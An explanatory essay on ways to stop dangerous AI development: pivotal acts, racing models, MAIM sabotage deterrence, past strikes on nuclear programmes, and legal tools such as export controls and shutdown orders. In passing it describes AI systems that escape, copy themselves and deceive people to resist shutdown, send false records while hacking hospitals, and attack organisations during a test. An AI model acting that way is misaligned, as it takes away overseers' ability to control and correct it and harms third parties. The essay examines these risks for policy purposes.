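Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, objects to using AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He defines this broadly, to include hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, making threats, and running mass media campaigns to get competitors closed by legal means. He thinks such a plan would be harmful even if alignment turned out to be easy and the developer could trust its AI completely, because people would have to spend years preparing for it. He wrote the essay because he had met at least a dozen people who seriously recommended such acts, though he didn't think the leading laboratories agreed with them.

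His first worry is hiring. The project would need employees who could tolerate a very hostile attitude to the rest of the world. They would find it hard to work in good faith with other institutions, which would then avoid them. As the team grew, its members would know each other less well and start to suspect that anyone with doubts might betray the plan. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves. That would be the worst time to hurry, because they would need to decide then whether the AI was safe.

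Critch accepts that one safe AGI would not protect the world from the other projects, but he denies that the first developer must therefore stop them itself. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI, and it can show these to influential people who didn't believe in the danger. Those people could then help regulate the other projects. Critch later proposed a "pivotal process" along these lines.

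Critch also separates two ideas that people often combine. The first is that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, such as when an AGI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He favours this, because disabling chips (with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, for example) would do less harm than bombing buildings. The second is that AI developers should plan to build this capability themselves. He opposes this, partly because an AI asked to carry out or even design such an attack might be deceiving its makers, and partly because other companies would fear any developer with such a plan.

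The distinction shows that someone can want an off switch for the world's AI without wanting a laboratory to own it, but it leaves open who should own it instead and how they would get it. One commenter complained that "Humanity should do X" isn't a plan, and that people propose pivotal acts mostly because they can't persuade institutions like the United Nations to care. Yudkowsky told Critch that Idea A sounded obviously impossible in real life, and challenged him to get gain-of-function research banned first.

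Critch hopes that demonstrations will persuade outsiders, but another commenter thought that an ordinary success, such as a self-driving car, would not move governments to act. A demonstration would have to show that AGI could at least threaten to transform the world, and one that impressive might start an arms race.

### A model of the race

Critch's claim about racing is that if one developer means to shut the others down, they will all hurry more and take fewer precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a mathematical model of such a race nine years before his essay. It has five quantities:

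- *n* is the number of teams trying to build the first AI.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If *µ* is small, a team can easily win by cutting corners.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

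Each team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow a team down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0.

In the simplest version, no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Suppose every team has chosen the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the higher chance of winning adds *εse*/*µ* to its expected payoff. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop lowering their safety levels when the gain equals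 the loss, at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that formula gives 1 or more, they take every precaution.

With two teams and *µ* = 0.5, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of *s* = 0.5/(1 × 2) = 0.25, so the chance of disaster is 75%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.5. At an enmity of 0.25, both teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster for these cases and two variations, all with *µ* = 0.5.

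| Enmity | Two teams, capabilities unknown | Two teams, capabilities known to all | Five teams, capabilities unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 42% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 90% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is only slightly ahead has to drop most of its precautions to stay ahead. If the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. This version probably fits the present better, since developers publish test results and can see roughly how capable their rivals are.

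A pivotal act would affect the model through *e*, which measures how bad a team thinks it would be for a rival to win. Losing to a rival who will destroy your computers, and perhaps go on to rule over you, is much worse than losing to one who will sell a better product. If every team expected the winner to carry out a pivotal act, *e* would rise and all of them would choose less safety. The developer planning the act would also value winning more, since it thinks the world depends on its being first.

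The percentages aren't forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI determines the outcome, that all teams are equally hostile, and that each knows exactly how much danger it adds by skimping on safety. A developer that wrongly thinks its AI is safe would take bigger risks than the model predicts. The model does show that Critch's argument can hold even if nobody is foolish or malicious, since every team in it wants to avoid disaster and still accepts a large chance of one.

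### Would the intention make much difference?

One critic of Critch replied that developers already have more than enough reasons to race, so a plan for a pivotal act would add little. In the model, when two teams don't know each other's capabilities, increasing their enmity from 0.9 to 1 raises the chance of disaster only from 72% to 75%, but increasing it from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the chance from zero to 29%. So the critic is right if developers are already bitter rivals, but not if they still trust each other enough to hold back. Critch's argument is also stronger if the plan might spoil a future agreement to slow down.

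The same critic added that an aligned AGI might try to stop other dangerous AI even if its makers had not intended it to. Almost any large, long-term task would go badly if somebody else's AI destroyed the world, so an AGI working on one would have a reason to prevent that. Other laboratories could foresee this and would have some cause for fear even if nobody planned a pivotal act. That weakens Critch's case a little, though they would surely be less afraid of a possible side effect than of a declared goal.

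Another commenter thought Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them to the alternative. The commenter accepted that intending to act alone would cause problems, but thought it was still more likely to succeed than getting governments to act together, by "multiple orders of magnitude". That is a very strong claim, because even a factor of 100 would mean that getting governments to act together had at most a 1% chance of success. Critch answered that nobody can assess the act separately from the years of preparation, because the fear and mistrust caused by the preparation would change the situation in which the developer acted.

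A more moderate proposal is that nobody should found a project to carry out a pivotal act, but that good people who find themselves able to carry one out should do so. The commenter who suggested this argued that if someone's AI can destroy every competing project, others are probably close behind, and existing regulations have failed to stop them. He doubted that such a norm would speed up the race, because people who wanted power would act anyway, and good people should be content for any other good person to get there first.

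This avoids the worst of the hiring problem, since the developer doesn't have to choose staff for their willingness to attack the world. But it may not avoid the fear. If a company publicly followed the norm, its rivals would know that it might destroy their hardware as soon as it could. They would also have to trust its view of who counts as good. If it kept the norm secret, a departing employee could reveal it.

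The commenter agreed that acting with an AI that only seemed aligned would be very dangerous. He saw the decision as ordinary cost-benefit analysis and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to get it systematically wrong. Critch's essay gives one reason, which is the pressure to act before the chance disappears. The number of teams is another. If five teams reach this point with unsafe AIs and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its own to be safe, there is about a 41% chance that at least one makes the mistake. That team would act even if the others correctly decided to wait.

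## Could a state stop rival projects by sabotage or force?

A government could attack a rival's AI project with the spies, hackers and bombers it already has. This avoids the worst problem with a pivotal act, which is having to build a trusted AI first, and the worst problem with diplomacy, which is needing the rival's agreement. But it risks a war between countries that may have nuclear weapons.

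### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known proposal of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state would not try to get superintelligence for itself alone, because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

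Rivals have a reason to stop a state from building superintelligence whether or not alignment is hard. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, a state that keeps control of its superintelligence can threaten its rivals' security, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and wider hostilities. They think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. To make the stand-off safer, they suggest that states tell each other in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and accept inspections that use AI to check a project without revealing its secrets.

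MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, but under MAIM a state has to act before the harm occurs, against a research project it can see only partly. If it waits too long, it may be unable to retaliate.

### What the threat needs in order to work

A state can't threaten a project that it doesn't know about. Big data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of land and electricity, but it is hard to tell from their size what the computers inside are doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a breakthrough in methods if they mainly watched hardware. Kimi K2.5, for example, nearly matched GPT-5 with far less training compute. But Kimi K2.5 came after GPT-5, and the first superintelligence will probably need far more computing power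 than later copies, which would make the first project the easiest to spot.

The two sides also need to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research with little human help and each generation builds a better one. Forbidding this is sensible, but the threshold is hard to define because companies already use AI in their research and the human share of the work shrinks gradually. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the proposal needs clearer limits, set early enough for a rival to notice a breach and respond. But an early limit would also cover a lot of ordinary commercial work, and a government might reasonably doubt that anyone would start a war over that.

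The attacker must then be able to disable the project. Data centres are large and fragile, and an enemy can reach them. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But a finished model is a file, which its owner can copy and keep elsewhere. An attack after training might only reduce how many copies the owner can run, so the attacker would do much better to act earlier, when the evidence is weaker.

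The threat is also unequal. The United States has far more AI compute than China, so American projects have more spare capacity to survive an attack. China has fewer sites to lose, but it also has less reason to expect that sabotage would stop American projects.

Even a successful attack on a rival's project might start a war. How much risk of war is worth taking depends on how sure the attacker is that the project will produce superintelligence unless somebody stops it. Let *p* be the probability that it will, and *D* the damage the attacker expects to suffer if it does. An attack stops the project with probability *s* and starts a war with probability *w*, and the war would do damage *W*. The attacker's expected loss is *pD* if it does nothing and *p*(1 − *s*)*D* + *wW* if it attacks, so attacking is the better choice when *psD* is greater than *wW*. If a war would be as bad as the rival's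 success, the condition becomes *p* > *w*/*s*.

The table applies this to three kinds of attack, with invented probabilities.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Chance of starting a war | How sure the attacker must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Open cyberattack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 20% |
| Bombing | 0.8 | 0.5 | 63% |

Now suppose that one in 20 of the rival's large projects is close to superintelligence, and that the attacker's spies judge each project correctly 90% of the time. They would correctly flag 4.5% of all projects and wrongly flag 9.5%, so only about 32% of the flagged projects would be close to superintelligence. That probability is high enough to justify sabotage or a cyberattack but not bombing. A state that reasoned this way would sabotage its rivals fairly often, and about two thirds of the projects it hit would not have been close to superintelligence.

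The rivals would notice and have good reasons to hide and protect even harmless projects, which would make the spies' judgements less accurate and the next mistake more likely. This is why the proposal's inspections matter so much. If better information raised the spies' accuracy from 90% to 99%, about 84% of alarms would be correct. But a state that lets its rival inspect its most valuable laboratories is already cooperating with it, and much of MAIM's appeal was that it did not require the target's agreement.

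### Will states really make the threat?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the argument as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and use force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. That forecast depends on what leaders believe about AI, because a government that regards it as a useful commercial technology won't risk a war to stop a rival from improving it.

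*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when AGI might tempt states to attack. According to the finding quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Nearly the same beliefs would make MAIM's threat credible. Deterrence therefore requires leaders who are frightened enough to attack a real bid for superintelligence but won't attack at the first doubtful sign of one.

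The state making the bid also has to respond sensibly to the threat. It might conclude that it can finish before anyone stops it. If it expects its rivals to attack anyway, it might hurry, or attack their projects first.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer some of the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. In their view, capable states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is better to agree on stabilising measures beforehand than to improvise in a crisis. This is a good reply to people who think that merely discussing MAIM is reckless. It does little to solve the observability problem, because a state determined to stop a rival's project could still attack the wrong one or act too late.

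Deterrence between states also does little to stop developers that are not states. As training gets cheaper, there will be more of them, and some will be hard to find or threaten. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and propose a separate policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from rogue actors. That policy would have to rely mostly on law.

A state could also try to make itself less vulnerable, so that a rival's success would frighten it less. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, advocate riding out the transition to AGI. This would lower *D* in the calculation above and so reduce the temptation to attack. The strategy works only for dangers that a country can survive, and an AI that escaped everyone's control might not be one.

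### The debate over strikes on Chinese data centres

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report recommends that American policymakers run an exercise to work out in what circumstances, and by what means, they might try to keep China from building AGI. Its other recommendations include tracking progress towards AGI, setting up diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the nine recommendations listed in the summary mentions military strikes, though the report soon attracted headlines about bombing China.

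Such an exercise would have to consider strikes as one option. A state that had fallen behind could also sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or a cyberattack, according to passages quoted in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026). Stokes thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He also observes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". But he warns that bombing would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

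The report considers intervention only if AGI is imminent or already exists. The United States currently leads by some months, so the case for intervention would arise if a surprise breakthrough had given China AGI, or brought it close, before the United States. At an online event in early September, Stokes said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures.

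RAND has already run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants play the president's most senior security advisers and recommend a response to a crisis caused by advanced AI. An exercise doesn't commit anyone to an attack, and it may show officials how little they would know when they had to decide.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the non-profit Project on Government Oversight, objected that strikes would risk a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of what somebody might later do with them. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times*, argued in 凤凰网 that China should treat such an attack as a declaration of war. He said China should retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific region and against targets in the United States itself, and should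 keep strengthening its nuclear forces. Hu said his aim was to deter a war.

Hu doesn't speak for the Chinese government, but his article shows how easily one deterrent threat can cancel another. If American leaders believed him, they might put the chance that bombing would start a war at 90% instead of the 50% in the table. They would then have to be more than 100% sure that the project was about to succeed, so bombing could never be worthwhile on those assumptions.

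Some of the report's other findings also weaken the case for force. CNAS says that AGI would not automatically give either country geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. If China's success would be only a tenth as bad for the United States as a war, none of the three attacks in the table would be worthwhile, however good the intelligence was. CNAS also doubts that China is currently organised around a race to AGI, and warns that AGI may arrive gradually and without anyone being able to observe it. Anyone designing an exercise would have to allow for such an arrival, because the president would then have no clear moment to act.

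MAIM's supporters could reply that they are talking about superintelligence, which is much more dangerous than AI at roughly human level. But if AGI can quickly build its own successors, a state that waits for superintelligence may wait too long. Whether attacking an AGI project makes sense therefore depends a lot on how fast AI would improve after AGI, which Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about.

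### What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes?

No state is known to have destroyed a data centre to stop dangerous AI, so the closest evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) found that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

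The delay is hard to reduce to a single number because it depends on what Iraq intended before the attack. The attack may have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years if Iraq was already determined to use the reactor for weapons, but it may have made a bomb more likely if Iraq was as hesitant as Braut-Hegghammer describes.

Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. Hendrycks and colleagues mention it as a precedent. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the site's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials believed it had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka disputed this in *Are Cyber-Weapons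 Effective?* (2013), arguing that the evidence was inconclusive and that Iran's ability to enrich uranium had kept growing. Still, Stuxnet did not lead to a war, which supports the idea that covert sabotage is less likely to escalate than bombing.

In June 2025 Israel, and then the United States, bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought that Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. The strikes destroyed a lot of equipment but also made it harder to see what was left, because Iran suspended cooperation with Grossi's inspectors, who then could not verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran and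 the United States were at war.

Most estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet and by the 2025 strikes fall between a few months and two years. These estimates are uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without the attacks, and the officials who made them often had a stake in the answer. Iraq responded to the Osirak attack by trying harder and hiding its work better, and Iran also became more secretive after the 2025 strikes. A government that lost its data centres might do the same, especially if it had treated AGI as one goal among many.

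Two years is a long time in AI, so a delay of that length could be very valuable. But it would wear off in a way that a nuclear delay doesn't, because the compute needed to reach a given AI capability keeps falling, while the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Ho and colleagues found that the compute requirement falls about sixfold a year. After two years it would be 36 times lower, so a state that had kept only 3% of its chips could train a model as capable as the one it was working on when it was attacked. At a more cautious rate of threefold a year, it would need about 11%.

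These figures assume that researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods and that the target learns about them. The attacker would probably be one of the main sources of those methods. If it kept developing AI after disabling its rival's data centres, its discoveries would leak and help the rival catch up. It could prolong the delay only by slowing its own research as well.

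## What can governments already do by law to stop a developer?

A government can order a company on its own territory to stop, and can punish it for refusing, so it doesn't need spies or bombers. It can use export controls, pre-release approval requirements for models, emergency orders, court injunctions, and liability for harm. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market in a single day.

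### Export controls and the withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Export controls ban sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a licence. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department doesn't publish these letters. It had used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter was much broader. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm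 Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no way to block only foreigners at short notice. Late that night it disabled both models for everyone, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

The government acted after another American company warned senior officials that researchers had got around the models' safeguards. Users who did the same could have used the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

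Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

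Mayer Brown considers this use of the government's powers new. Commerce had never treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely was not an export if the user didn't receive the code. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce didn't have it. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its authority.

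On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and gave Anthropic's foreign employees access to it again. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access the next day. In the announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users.

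The controls lasted 18 days. They show that a government can very quickly stop a company from distributing a model, without a new law. They are weaker evidence that it could stop dangerous AI, because the letter did not forbid Anthropic from training models. Still, a long ban on access by foreign staff would probably have slowed its research.

Export law restricts who may receive a technology, so it is also poorly suited to the danger of an AI that pursues the wrong goals. In July, Mythos 5 attacked real organisations during AISI's test, with no foreign spy involved. AISI is British, so under the June letter it would have needed a licence to run that test.

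### Approval before release

A licensing law would require every developer above some threshold to show that a model is safe and get permission before releasing it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated such licences in 2023, but the federal government later turned against regulation.

The United States still has no licensing law. In Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, President Trump asked developers to let the government examine new models for 30 days before they give other partners access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that whether the order covers a model depends on classified tests of its cyber abilities, so a model dangerous in some other way might escape review. The order calls the process voluntary and expressly says it does not create a licence. Another article in Just Security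 argued that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress, and that courts would have blocked any attempt.

Even so, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He sets out the evidence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. In July the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner thinks the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer.

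He is probably right about the effect, since OpenAI's chief executive publicly called the limited release "bad news". But a licence that depends on fear is less reliable than one based on a statute. A developer with good lawyers might refuse the next request, and the government would then have to defend its powers in court.

The rules are also secret. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but declined to publish it, and the non-profit Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

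### The Accord and the three bills

On September 29, 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. If an auditor finds that a company has broken a promise, the Accord gives nobody the power to make the company stop.

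Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The table compares them with the Accord and the European Union's AI Act.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Can the government block a release? | Can it limit training? |
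|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, in effect | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Yes, but without binding federal safety standards | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Yes, every advanced model would need approval | Not directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, within the EU | No |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that directly addresses how fast companies develop AI. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, make companies specify and keep to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the inputs to their development. Compute is presumably one of those inputs, so CAISI could cap training runs. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

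The bill would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone, including the companies' own staff, uses them. This is a big advantage over rules that apply only to public release, because a developer could lose control of a model it had never released, especially if it was using the model to build the next one.

But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues found, it would fall about 15-fold in that time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors have since revised, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). After 18 months, a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 7 × 10²⁴ operations and would have no obligations to the regulator.

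None of the three is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Its sponsors say it sets minimum standards that states may add to, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The other two would also leave stronger state laws in place. This is a recent change for at least the FRONTIER Act, since *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that its July version would have overridden some state rules.

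### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of what GPT-4 took.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or require the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

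An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on July 27, 2026. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay does not apply to the rules for general-purpose models.

The Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, so the Commission could remove an American model from the European market. But the Act exempts military uses, as well as research and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore can't forbid a training run, even in the EU, and can only make it less profitable by threatening to keep the finished model out of Europe.

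### Emergency orders

An emergency order lets an official stop a particular model before the case for stopping it has been argued. The Commerce Department would gain this power almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

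Such an order could work within hours if the company obeyed it and still controlled the model. If the company had lost control, officials would have to find another way to stop the computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI's electricity fast enough today. The paper treats cutting the power as the last of six possible responses, each of which could fail.

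| Response | Who has to act | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | Developer or user company | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Cut network access and cancel passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Its operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it |
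| Force others to cut the network | Internet and hosting companies | Officials miss a connection or lack clear legal power |
| Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the AI is also running abroad |

In one example, a medium-sized firm adapts a leading developer's model for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, while sending the firm false records. The original developer controls neither the adapted model nor the machines, so it can't shut the AI down.

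Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and about which institution should act. Finding the machines is hard because running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a model could run at many small sites. Backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

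How much protection six responses give depends on whether they fail independently. With a 30% chance of failure each, all six would fail less than 0.1% of the time if their failures were independent, but 30% of the time if they always failed together. An AI acting to keep itself running would try to make them fail together, for instance by deceiving the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

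The white paper deals with a moderately dangerous AI on identifiable hardware. In a catastrophe, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, though that wouldn't help them find the machines or disable the generators. An AI that could copy itself to new computers faster than officials could respond would probably survive anyway. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to carry out the decision.

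### Courts and liability

Colgan and colleagues think the courts are the realistic way to shut down a company's AI if the company won't do it voluntarily. A judge can issue an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, and can punish anyone who disobeys. A temporary injunction may take only days to get, or hours in an emergency.

To get an injunction, somebody has to bring a case and show that the developer is probably breaking the law or about to break it. No federal law forbids a company to train a dangerous AI, so a judge could act much more easily against an AI that was already hacking into hospitals than against a training run that might produce one. An injunction also binds only the parties to the case and people working with them, so other developers could carry on.

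Courts can also restrain the government, as an Anthropic customer asked one to do in June. Models with published weights are harder to restrict by law. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little legal room to regulate them.

Liability works more slowly, by making developers pay for harm after it happens. The SAFE AI Act would hold them liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would cover an incident like the one in AISI's test. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful before a regulator notices a problem. It works best for harms small enough for the developer to pay for.

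Suppose a company worth $1 trillion wants to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If the company expects to earn $50 billion from the model, it will do better by releasing the model. In the extreme case of extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

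### When the law gets in the way

Developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, but antitrust law may prevent them. It forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay better products could look like one.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on these grounds, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Similar public statements by several executives are fairly weak evidence of an agreement. But even a weak suit can discourage companies from discussing a pause, because their lawyers will worry about how the discussion would look in court.

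Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption that would let companies talk about safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

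If a law required every developer to slow down, companies wouldn't have to agree on a limit with their rivals. The law would also bind any developer that preferred not to slow down.

### Where a country's law stops

All these tools depend on a government's power over people, companies or property within its reach. The June letter affected customers worldwide because Anthropic is an American company, but it would not have stopped Moonshot in China from training its next model. The EU can deny a foreign developer European customers, but the developer may decide it can do without them.

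Export controls on chips can reach foreign developers, who may need hardware that only a few countries can supply. They are much less useful once a developer has published a model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still reduce the danger, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

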